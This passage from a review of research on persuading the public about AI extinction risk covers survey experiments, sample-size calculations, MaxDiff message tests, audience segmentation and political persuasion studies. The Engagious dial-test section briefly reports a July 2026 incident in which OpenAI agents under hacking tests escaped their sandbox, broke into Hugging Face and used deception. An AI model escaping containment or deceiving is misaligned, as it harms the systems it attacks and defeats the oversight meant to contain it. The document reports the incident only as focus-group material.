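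Critics can reply that their argument was mainly about resources, not how worried individuals feel. Hoes and Gilardi trace the distraction argument to an older concern that misguided fears about AI would divert resources. A survey respondent can give both extinction and bias high ratings, but if a parliamentary committee has time for ten hearings on AI and spends four on extinction, it has six left for everything else, even if every voter is just as worried about bias as before. Research budgets and front pages are limited in the same way. Price accepts that time and money are limited, and recommends that the two camps work together to waste less of both. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open whether extinction warnings have in fact taken resources from other work on AI.

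An experiment that randomises individual readers cannot show whether warnings about extinction take attention away from other harms. Researchers would have to count hearings, grants and news stories on each kind of harm over several years, then estimate what the counts would have been without the warnings. The warnings might even increase the total. If they persuade a legislature to set up a committee on AI, campaigners against biased algorithms would gain hearings from it.

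### Fearful and hopeful articles

While the headline experiments varied the subject of the message, Johanna, then a master's student at Oxford, varied its emotional tone. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three articles, all of which explained that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused only on the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

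The fearful article raised people's estimates of the risk most. On a seven-point scale, it increased the share who called the existential risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. It also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one increased it most on average, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. People who read the fearful or the hopeful article were slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or talk to someone about the risks.

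Johanna thinks the hopeful article won support for regulation by making regulation seem more effective, and partly by being more believable. This would fit Kim Witte's theory that a frightening message needs to include a workable remedy. However, Johanna randomly assigned the articles people read, not their feelings or beliefs. She found that people who felt more fear also supported regulation more, but some of them may have been nervous about AI and in favour of regulating it before reading.

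Johanna also tested only one article for each tone. A commenter on her summary pointed out that some other difference between the three could explain the results, and the only way to rule this out is to write several fearful articles and several hopeful ones. She says that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and had trouble choosing between statistical methods, so some of her significant results may be chance findings of the kind that Hoes and Gilardi tried to correct for. A campaign could reasonably start from her finding that fear raises alarm while hope does at least as well at winning support for a law, but it should repeat the test with its own material.

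### A minute of information about nuclear winter

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) tested whether information about a catastrophe changes what people want their government to do. Paul Ingram, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, surveyed 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in January 2023. Half of each sample spent a minute looking at two infographics about nuclear winter, the global cooling that soot from burning cities could cause. The infographics drew on a study that estimated a full-scale war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people. This group also read that scientists disagree about the scale of the effect.

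Everyone then read two fictional news reports in which Russia explodes three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people, and rated several possible responses by the West.

| | Supported a nuclear strike, without infographics | Supported a nuclear strike, with infographics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | −3.6 points |
| United Kingdom | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | −2.9 points |

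Ingram describes these as falls of 16% and 13% in the number of supporters, but his own counts give 17% and 14%. A later passage in his report attaches the two pairs of counts to the wrong countries. He also says that all his key findings are statistically significant at the 95% level, but these two appear not to be, since an ordinary test on his counts gives p-values of about 0.08 for the United States and 0.15 for the United Kingdom. Combining the countries gives a fall of 3.3 points, with a p-value of 0.02 and a plausible range of 0.4 to 6.1 points. So the infographics probably reduced support for a nuclear strike, but the effect could have been tiny.

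The report's headline is that support fell by a third among people who vote for the governing parties. It fell from 24.6% to 15.8% among American Democrats and from 33.3% to 22.3% among British Conservatives. The number of supporters fell by 30 among Democrats but by only 27 in the whole American sample, so it must have risen slightly among the other Americans. Perhaps only Democrats responded to the infographics, or perhaps chance spread a small effect unevenly. Either way, a reader who saw only the headline would expect a much bigger effect than Ingram found in the public as a whole.

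As ScienceAlert noted, the report has not gone through peer review. It is also unclear which part of the treatment mattered. Before seeing the infographics, the informed group had to estimate how many people would die in a nuclear war from blast, radiation and starvation, and that alone might make someone cautious. Still, a strength of Ingram's experiment is that, unlike most of the AI studies, it asked people to choose a response to a specific crisis. One minute of reading produced an effect of a few points, on a question where about four-fifths of people already declined to support a strike.

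### Studies that compare people with their earlier selves

A cheaper method is to ask people the same question before and after showing them a message. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes research by Alexia Georgiadis in which 500 Americans and Dutch people, in ten surveys of 50, read an article or watched a video about AI and extinction, such as a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate more than articles did.

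Nobody in the study answered both questions without seeing a warning in between, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise the warnings caused. Participants could also easily guess what the researchers hoped to find. The first question may itself have raised some people's estimates by making them think about the risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in a survey of AI researchers that asked about extinction. He argued that the wording of such questions promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

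Georgiadis also asked people to list three events that could cause extinction. She counted a message as effective for anyone who mentioned AI for the first time or moved it up the list, which was 40% of participants on average. She didn't subtract those who moved AI down the list, so the message would appear to have raised many people's awareness even if their answers had only varied at random.

*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* shows how much people's answers can vary when they are asked the same question twice. AI Impacts, a group best known for surveying AI researchers, asked about 570 Americans in four polls how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered. It then showed each person a short argument and asked again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer.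 The average rise was 1.3 points. Roughly 100 people therefore raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seventeen.

AI Impacts included a decoy among the eleven arguments. It was introduced as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but the decoy was only that AI might contribute a lot to music. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument. It ranked third from last at raising their risk estimates, still ahead of the argument that many experts are worried. A commenter suggested that the expert argument failed because it mentioned a 5% chance of extinction. Participants' average estimate had started at 24%, so 5% might have sounded reassuring.

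The most troubling result for campaigners came from the first of the four polls, in which AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument. Twenty-one people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 left them unchanged. A split at least that uneven among the 28 who changed their estimates would happen by chance about one time in 80. After AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates rose slightly overall. The polls took place one after another, so this was not a randomised comparison, and AI Impacts calls the work "small and scrappy". But campaigns about AI will usually face opposition, and most other studies of extinction warnings have tested them without counterarguments.

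### The Harvard event

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) describes an event in March 2026 where the audience did hear some objections. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book on extinction from AI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Of about 180 people there, 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

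The survey asked for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up. How much they moved depended on how much they said they already knew:

| Previous exposure to the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
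|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

*One further person had heard nothing about the arguments.*

Kestin and Soares also report that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This looks much larger than a rise of six points because people chose from seven ranges, and the median only had to cross from the 40–60% range into the 60–80% range to rise by 20 points.

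The event probably changed some minds, since little else could have affected the audience in an hour, and it makes sense that newcomers would change their views most. But the size of the change is uncertain because there was no control group. Some people may have raised their estimates out of politeness, or because they had just spent an hour picturing the disaster. Asking a second audience the same questions before and after an hour on another subject would at least show how much answers change without the event. People also rated their previous knowledge only after the event, and those who had just changed their minds may have been more willing to say they had known little. Another 40 people completed only the first survey. If none of them changed their views, the average rise among everyone who started would be about four points.

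Self-selection causes a different problem. It makes the result a poor guide to how other people would respond, though it doesn't cast doubt on the rise among those who attended. They had chosen to spend an evening hearing about extinction from AI, and they arrived with an average estimate of 50%. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question was 5%.

Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and Kestin was studying an event he had moderated, so both had a stake in the result. The audience was also answering questions set by the men on stage. This is no reason to suspect them of dishonesty, and they set out most of the study's weaknesses themselves. But someone with no stake in the outcome should run the next study, with a control group.

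### Newer evidence

Few experiments seem to have been published since then. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, surveyed 815 Americans between January and May 2026, mainly to test whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. Most participants read neutral articles in one of two versions. For instance, one version said that AI systems "behave in ways" that surprise mathematicians, while the other said that they "exhibit patterns" that surprise them. The wording made little or no difference.

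A further 97 people read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The results were inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, a question much closer to existential risk.

Hou and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 147,324 for the change in views about society, which means that the data were that many times more likely if people's answers had really shifted than if they hadn't. Chance is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but people may have changed their answers to please the researchers rather than because they had changed their minds. Hou and colleagues compared the readers of the catastrophe articles only with their own earlier answers, although the people who read neutral articles answered the same questions and could have served as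 a control group. They also asked different questions about safety testing before and after the reading, so the change of questions may explain some of the fall in confidence.

### How many people an experiment needs

A control group is of little use if it is too small. Suppose that half the public supports a law, and a researcher wants to know whether an advert raises support by some amount *d*, written as a fraction, so that 5 points is 0.05. The usual aim is an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, using the 5% threshold for significance. The number of people needed in each group is then

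n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.25 ÷ d² ≈ 4 ÷ d².

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The 0.25 measures how much yes-or-no answers vary when opinion is evenly split, and it counts twice because both groups contribute random error. The number of people needed quadruples when the effect halves. An effect of 5 percentage points needs 4 ÷ 0.0025 = 1,600 people in each group, and an effect of 1 point needs 40,000.

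To detect an effect of d standard deviations, an experiment needs about 16 ÷ d² people per group. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a pair of experiments on making distant policy risks feel close, aimed for 300 people per group to detect an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. The formula gives 16 ÷ 0.23², or about 302.

Running the sum backwards shows what the studies of existential-risk messages could detect:

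| Study | People per group | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, June | about 1,200 | 6 points |
| Ingram, each country | 750 | 7 points |
| Johanna | about 300 | 12 points |
| Existential Risk Observatory, each article or video | 50 | 28 points |
| AI Impacts, each argument | about 45 | 30 points |

*For comparisons between two groups on a yes-or-no question with a 50% baseline, assuming groups of equal size.*

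Ingram could detect slightly smaller differences than this, because answers vary less when only a fifth of people agree. But the smallest difference he could reliably detect in each country was about 6 points, and he found about 3. Johanna had enough participants to show that reading an article persuades people more than reading none. If the true difference between a hopeful and a fearful article is 3 points, though, she would have needed about 4,400 people in each group to detect it.

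Small samples are a particular problem for studies that try to rank messages. In a follow-up in April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory showed seven articles and videos to 50 Americans each. It found that 52% of those who read an *Economist* piece became more aware of the risk, compared with about 30% for two items from Fox News, and suggested that trusted outlets work better. With groups of 50, a difference between two items must be about 20 points to be statistically significant. This gap is barely large enough, and comparing the best of seven items with the worst makes a gap of that size more likely to arise by chance. The items also differed in length, subject and speaker.

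If the real difference between two messages is 5 points, a threshold that high means a study with groups of 50 can only get a significant result by overestimating the difference about fourfold. When a campaign runs many small tests and keeps the winning messages, those messages will therefore tend to do worse in use than they did in the tests.

Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, tested four texts about AI risk on 25 people each, some of them friends and family. The differences between the texts were not significant, which was almost inevitable, because a study with groups of 25 can reliably detect only differences of about 40 points or more. Wilson also reports that 79% of readers became more concerned, and calls this proof that views are easy to influence. But he had no control group, and he got the figure by asking people whether the text had made them more concerned,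 a question to which many people will say yes out of politeness.

Larger experiments need not cost much. Wilson paid about $126 for 80 of his participants, or $1.57 each. At that price, two groups of 1,600 would cost about $5,000, which even a small charity might afford before spending far more on adverts. Two groups of 40,000 would cost about $126,000 and might be harder to recruit than to pay for, since Prolific had around 84,000 active participants in Britain and the United States combined when Ingram ran his survey. An effect of 1 point can still matter, since it amounts to 10,000 people per million who see an advert, but few organisations could confirm it with a survey experiment.

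Asking people the same question before and after a message can greatly reduce the number of participants needed if there is also a control group, because the researcher can then allow for where each person started. If people's first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, the number needed falls by about 64% (0.8 squared), from 1,600 per group to fewer than 600. Georgiadis had already asked her questions twice. Giving half of her 500 participants an article about something else would have created a control group at no extra cost and answered the main objection to her result.

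## Message tests that ask people which argument is most convincing

To compare 18 messages in a randomised experiment, a campaign would need a separate group of well over a thousand people for each message. It is much cheaper to show each person several messages and ask which is the most convincing. Several such tests have covered AI, and campaigners disagree about whether the results are a reason to stop talking about extinction.

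### Picking the best and the worst

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to find which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. The test used maximum difference scaling (MaxDiff), in which each person saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling message in each set.

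Forcing a choice avoids a common problem with rating scales, which is that many people give everything a high mark. It also produces a lot of data. The test involved 1,063 × 15 × 4 = 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each message. The simplest way to score a message is

score = (times chosen best − times chosen worst) ÷ times shown.

Suppose a message about jobs was shown 3,540 times, and people chose it as best 1,240 times and as worst 530 times. Its score would be (1,240 − 530) ÷ 3,540, or 0.20. If everyone chose at random, people would pick each message as best a quarter of the time and as worst equally often, so it would score about zero. With this many showings, chance would move a score by only about 0.02 either way, or slightly more because the same people answered repeatedly.

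Messages about jobs came first and those about children second. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk was the worst theme in all demographic groups, but in the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about inequality appealed most to those aged 25 to 34, and those about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

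The ranking of themes is less secure than the ranking of messages, because each theme's score depends on three sentences. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that it pulled down the whole theme, which would otherwise have averaged about zero. A different set of extinction messages might also have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that they could test only a few messages, but they argue that the theme matters more than the wording, since messages about jobs and children did well in every style they tried.

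People are also bad at predicting what they would do. The message about jobs did best in a test meant to predict action, yet people in the focus groups rarely connected their own jobs with politics.

### Dividing the public into segments

Trippenbach and colleagues also tried to find out which people a campaign should approach. They used a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. In 15 of the questions, people placed themselves somewhere between two opposite statements.

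The researchers first used principal component analysis to combine questions that people tended to answer alike into scales. Without this step, a simple grouping based on five questions about the economy and one about children would mostly reflect views on the economy. The three most informative scales captured 49% of the variation in people's answers.

They then used a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the public as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds and estimates how likely each person is to belong to each cloud. Someone with a 60% chance of belonging to one cloud and 40% to another goes into the first. To decide how many clouds to use, the researchers calculated the Bayesian information criterion,

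BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n,

where L measures how well the model fits the answers, k is the number of quantities the model has to estimate, and n is the number of people. Lower values are better. Adding clouds always improves the fit, but with 10,000 people each additional quantity costs ln 10,000, or about 9.2 points, so at some stage another cloud is no longer worthwhile. The researchers settled on 20.

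Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) identifies five of the 20 segments as promising: Tech-Positive Urbanites, Globalist Guardians, Anxious Alarmists, Diverse Dreamers and Stressed Strivers. They were chosen because they were more inclined to take civic action and also either worried more about some aspect of AI or felt their jobs were more exposed to it. The later paper concentrates on the Urbanites and on "World Guardians", who appear to be the Globalist Guardians under a new name.

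Tech-Positive Urbanites are educated people, mostly in mid-level office jobs, who use AI a lot and protest more often than other people. They are twice as likely as average to say that AI could soon do almost everything in their job. World Guardians are somewhat older and richer, vote regularly and sign petitions. They worry more about future generations than about their own jobs, and 57% are concerned about AI making decisions in war.

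Trippenbach and colleagues call these two segments the easiest to mobilise, which is partly circular because they chose the segments for being politically active. They also break down the message test results by characteristics such as age, sex and vote rather than by segment, so the results don't show whether World Guardians would respond better than others to particular messages. That matters because World Guardians seem the most likely to care about extinction.

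The segments may be less distinct than their names suggest. A statistical model may need several bell-shaped distributions to describe a lopsided spread of opinion, even when people don't fall into natural groups. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, a separate study of 2,911 British adults, divides the public into six groups. Neither number is wrong, because the right number of segments depends on what a campaign can afford to do differently for each. A charity that can afford only two adverts, for example, has little use for 20 segments.

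### Dial tests and the Hugging Face break-in

In a dial test, members of a focus group turn a dial to show how much they approve of what they are hearing. Researchers can then see which sentence made approval fall, and ask the group why. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of these tests on AI risk, held in late July and mid-August 2026. The firm ran separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

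The July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophic risks. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In the August script, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of a recent incident.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped from their sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Engagious, the agents also used deception. The full extent of the incident came to light between the two rounds, while Engagious was rewriting its script.

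Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They compared the real incident to *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Engagious reports that catastrophic risks, which had sounded speculative in July, now seemed plausible to conservatives as well as liberals, which fits the availability heuristic.

The most successful script began with present problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then moved on to Hugging Face, future catastrophes and, finally, specific laws. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" in general but would accept particular measures, such as mandatory incident reporting or a way to switch off an AI system in a crisis. Some liberals supported the measures but doubted that the government would enforce them competently.

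These results come from a small number of people. Engagious doesn't report the size of the groups or the dial readings, and focus groups usually have only about ten members, who hear and influence one another. Between the rounds, the firm also added the Hugging Face story, acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanising. Any of these changes, or a different set of participants, could have made the August script more credible. A better test would randomly assign groups in the same week to hear either the company heads or the Hugging Face story, with the rest of the script unchanged.

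Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against regulation, and respondents did not believe many of its claims about health, food and economic growth. That should not reassure campaigners much, because AI companies can afford to test their own scripts and would probably drop the claims that failed.

### Who should deliver the warning

Company heads understand the technology and appear to be speaking against their own interests when they warn about its dangers, but many people do not trust them. Omidyar Network (2025) found that both Republicans and Democrats named figures such as Mark Zuckerberg as the people in control of technology, and thought the same leaders benefited most from it. In the five-country survey by Trippenbach and colleagues, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did. When a chief executive calls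 his product dangerous, people who distrust developers may think he is boasting about its power or asking for rules that suit him.

People may trust independent experts to make rules about AI without being persuaded by their warnings. Fathom's *Rising AI Use, Rising Calls for Action* (2025) reports that Americans of both parties trust these experts to set limits on AI, while trust in government and industry to do so has stopped growing. But when AI Impacts tested eleven arguments, the one about how many experts were worried did worse than a decoy about music.

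For *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed almost 6,200 Americans statements by five public figures without saying who had made them. They ran the survey for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that opposes federal limits on state AI laws.

| Speaker | Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV | People who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60% |
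| Josh Hawley, Republican senator | AI works against the working man and for a rich elite | 44% |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Faster scientific progress from AI will greatly improve life | 38% |
| David Sacks, investor and White House adviser | America must cut red tape so that its AI companies win | 35% |
| Marc Andreessen, investor | AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, and developing it is a moral duty | 32% |

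Almost as many people disagreed with Andreessen (31%) as agreed with him, but only 18% disagreed with Altman. Toscano and Stone conclude that voters prefer careful stewardship of AI, or even condemnation of it, to sweeping praise.

The results do not show whether the Pope would make a good spokesman, because respondents did not know the statement was his. It may have won because few people object to moral discernment. The 44% agreement with Hawley's much harsher statement is more striking. None of the five statements mentioned extinction. Agreement also does not show that a statement changed anyone's mind, since people may already have held that view.

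To measure the effect of a messenger, researchers would have to keep the words the same and randomly vary the name attached to them. Separate groups could read the same warning from a retired general, a computer scientist or a chief executive, while another group read it without a name.

### Do people know what persuades them?

All these tests assume that the messages people judge most persuasive are the ones that persuade most. Daniel O'Keefe, a communication scholar, checked this in a 2018 review of 151 comparisons between two messages. The message people judged more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of them. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

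Other researchers defend people's judgements of how effective a message is. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages* (Dillard, Weber and Vail, 2007) combined 40 results and found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes afterwards. In *Does Perceived Message Effectiveness Predict the Actual Effectiveness of Tobacco Education Messages?* (Noar, Barker and colleagues, 2018), smokers who rated a message more highly were somewhat more likely to intend to quit (a correlation of 0.26) and to change their behaviour (0.20).

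O'Keefe replies that these correlations compare people, while a campaign needs to compare messages. An invented example shows the difference. Three people read a message about jobs, and three others read one about extinction. Each person rates the message out of ten, then rates their own willingness to act on the same scale.

| Message | Ratings of the message | Average | Willingness to act | Average |
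|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 9, 7, 5 | 7 | 8, 6, 4 | 6 |
| Extinction | 8, 6, 4 | 6 | 9, 7, 5 | 7 |

*The numbers are in the same order in both columns, so the person who rated the jobs message 9 scored 8 for willingness to act.*

People who gave higher ratings were generally more willing to act, with a correlation of 0.83 across all six people. But a campaign that chose the message with the higher average rating would choose the jobs message and get less action. O'Keefe's argument proves only that the usual evidence for ratings cannot show that they work, not that ratings mislead campaigns in practice.

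Political professionals do not seem to be much better than the public at predicting which messages persuade. For *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public* (2024), Broockman, Kalla and colleagues collected 172 messages that campaigners had used on 21 issues, such as legalising cannabis and cancelling student debt. They randomly assigned more than 23,000 people to read some of the messages or none, and measured how much each message changed opinions. They then asked 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 members of the public to predict the results. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), 91% of the practitioners said they had been directly involved in developing messages. The practitioners and the public both did barely better than chance, and so did practitioners with long experience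 or expertise in the issue.

This is only indirect evidence against MaxDiff, because guessing what will persuade other people is a different task from choosing what persuades oneself. It is much stronger evidence against letting a committee pick the slogan. Some forecasters have also done better. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, academics and practitioners predicted the effects of seven messages about masks more accurately than laypeople did, although everyone overestimated the effects.

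The predictions may be poor partly because different versions of a message tend to be about equally persuasive. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed the evidence on many ways of varying a message. The typical difference between two versions was a correlation of about 0.10 (roughly 0.2 standard deviations), and the version that worked better on average could easily do worse the next time.

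Campaigns can get around this problem without measuring behaviour every time, by randomly assigning people to messages and asking about their attitudes afterwards. O'Keefe's *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* covers 317 studies and finds that differences between messages look much the same whether researchers measure attitudes, intentions or behaviour. MaxDiff is still useful for choosing which messages from a long list to test this way, provided that the choice includes some that scored badly.

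### How a theme can come last and still work

Existential risk came last in the MaxDiff test, but in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more dangerous. The two results are compatible because MaxDiff only compares messages with one another. People choose one best and one worst message in each question, so the average score across all 18 messages must be about zero, and some must score below zero, whether all the messages are excellent or all are useless. The existential risk message could therefore come last and still be persuasive.

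Suppose that 2% of people who saw no message would write to their representative, compared with 4% of those who read a message about extinction and 7% of those who read one about jobs. The extinction message could come last in a MaxDiff test even though it doubled the share of people who wrote. Trippenbach and colleagues had no group that saw no message, so they could not have detected this effect.

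The two studies also measured different things. Denise might read about extinction, decide that the risk is larger than she had thought, and still say that her daughter's job is a better reason to sign a petition. The argument about extinction would have changed her beliefs, but the argument about jobs would be more likely to get her signature.

An average score can also hide a small group of enthusiasts. A message that people chose as best 15% of the time and as worst 45% of the time would score −0.30. But if most of the "best" choices came from the same people, they might be the committed minority that a campaign needs. A message that everybody finds fairly convincing could score better but produce fewer volunteers.

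Researchers could compare the messages directly by randomly assigning people to read about jobs, extinction or nothing relevant, then giving them a real chance to email their representative and counting the emails. They would need about 3,800 people in each group to reliably distinguish a 2% email rate from a 3% rate. At the $1.57 per participant that Noah Wilson paid in his small test, the three groups would cost about $18,000.

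### Present harms first, or extinction plainly

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigns to start with the harms people already worry about. They think many people see AI as part of a system that already works against them, alongside insecure jobs and distant institutions. Anger about several different harms could grow into a general demand for regulation, much as worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into concern for "the environment". Laws passed in response to a suicide linked to a chatbot could require safety testing before release, independent audits and whistleblower protections. These measures might also help prevent a catastrophe.

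They do not claim this would happen automatically. A legislature might respond to the suicides with an age limit on chatbots and consider the problem solved, so the strategy requires campaigners to keep connecting each harm to the need for broader rules.

Nate Soares, who gave the Harvard talk about extinction, takes the opposite view in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025). He thinks people notice embarrassment, so a speaker who treats belief in the danger of extinction as shameful teaches the audience to dismiss it. He describes a dinner at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest thing any of them said was that AI might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

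Soares's other main example is SB 1047, a California bill that, by his account, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. After the governor vetoed the bill, one drafter concluded that an even milder one might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken SB 1047 for an ordinary attempt to regulate a young industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. He admits that the veto fits both explanations.

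His requests for endorsements of his book on extinction also got a warmer response than he expected. Of about seven national security professionals he approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. But most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment. According to Kestin and Soares, 96% of survey respondents after the Harvard event agreed that existential risk from AI should be a global priority, but that audience was self-selected. Soares's evidence shows that some influential people will listen to a blunt warning, but not how Denise would react to one.

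Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum, raised further objections to the essay *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*. One asked whose vote a stronger SB 1047 would have won, since the companies and investors lobbying against it would only have fought harder. Soares replied that he remembered expecting his version to be less likely to pass but better for the public debate, though he said this might be hindsight. The same critic thought officials had become more receptive mainly because AI had improved, which would have happened no matter how campaigners talked. Another participant, who considers catastrophe possible but not the most likely outcome, said he could not honestly demand that AI development "stop" without knowing how. He compared such a demand to that of the Iranian leftists who wanted the Shah gone without considering what would replace him.

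Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes a position somewhere between the two sides. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says that some early warnings used language that recalled religion or science fiction and demanded extreme action without enough evidence, which made a backlash inevitable. He wants people to discuss the risks soberly and factually. His company stands to lose a lot from the measures Soares favours, but a campaigner can reject his policies and still take his advice about tone.

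The choice between the two strategies depends partly on which law a campaign wants. In the first round of the Engagious tests, people supported all six proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes, so a campaign for safety testing may not need to convince anyone of the risk of extinction. A campaign to halt the development of superintelligence almost certainly does, because lost jobs and harmful chatbots would hardly justify such a drastic step. The successful Engagious script used both strategies and described catastrophe openly once it had people's attention.

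### Is it misleading to start with jobs?

A campaigner who is terrified of extinction but talks only about jobs gives the audience a false impression of his motives. Soares objects partly because he thinks people notice. He says it looks "fishy", and an audience that senses a hidden motive may assume a worse one, such as helping established companies shut out competitors. The objection is also moral, since people have reason to want to know a campaign's real purpose before they put their names to it.

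Defenders can reply that every campaign selects its arguments. If the campaigner believes that AI threatens jobs, and the proposed law would help, he has not lied and his listeners can judge the law on its merits. Discussing what people already care about is not contemptuous either. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that treating all political persuasion as manipulation insults the voters it persuades.

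This reply works as long as the campaign and its supporters have the same interests. Suppose Denise signs a petition for a bill that would protect children from chatbots and also require safety tests. During negotiations, the sponsors offer to keep one part and drop the other. If the charity gives up the protection for children, it will have used her signature for a purpose she never heard about. The charity could have avoided this by telling her at the start that it worked on both problems and considered extinction the more serious one.

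Such openness may reduce persuasion less than campaigners fear. *Variations of Standpoint Explicitness in Advertising* (2010) reports an earlier analysis by O'Keefe of 35 comparisons, in which messages that stated their conclusion more explicitly were more persuasive. Those studies tested the effect of spelling out what people should believe or do, such as using condoms, not the effect of disclosing a more alarming reason for the request. Researchers could test disclosure by giving everyone the same message about jobs and adding, for a random half, a sentence saying that the campaigners' greatest fear is human extinction.

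## Experiments on political and climate persuasion

Researchers have run far more persuasion experiments on elections and climate change, some with tens of thousands of participants, than on existential risk. The results show roughly how large a campaign's effect could be and how long it might last.

### Leaflets, phone calls and doorstep visits

Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, tested whether contact from campaigns changes which candidate Americans support. They combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine studies of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election moved support by an average of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800. The plausible range was −0.29 to 0.55 points, so the true effect could easily be zero.

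Most earlier studies of doorstep visits were too small to be informative, so Kalla and Broockman ran new ones with the canvassing organisation Working America. The organisation first invited voters by post to take online surveys on dozens of topics, which made them less likely to connect the surveys with the visit. Canvassers then knocked on these voters' doors with either a political message or an irrelevant one. Kalla and Broockman compared only people who had opened the door, since a visit could not persuade the others. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months before the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, with a standard error of 0.020.

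The canvassers were capable of persuading voters. In the 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia, they had raised support for their candidate by about 11 points. Rival campaigns could not have cancelled out their work, because they had no way of knowing which voters had heard the political message.

Kalla and Broockman think the main reason is party labels. A voter who knows which candidate is the Democrat already has most of the information she needs to decide, and a leaflet rarely changes her decision. Contact worked better on ballot measures, where no party name appears beside the options, with an average effect of 3.2 points (plausible range 1.4 to 5.0). In primaries, where all the candidates belong to the same party, the average effect was 4.5 points. Kalla and Broockman call the primary result clearly significant, but their range for it, −1.4 to 10.4, includes zero.

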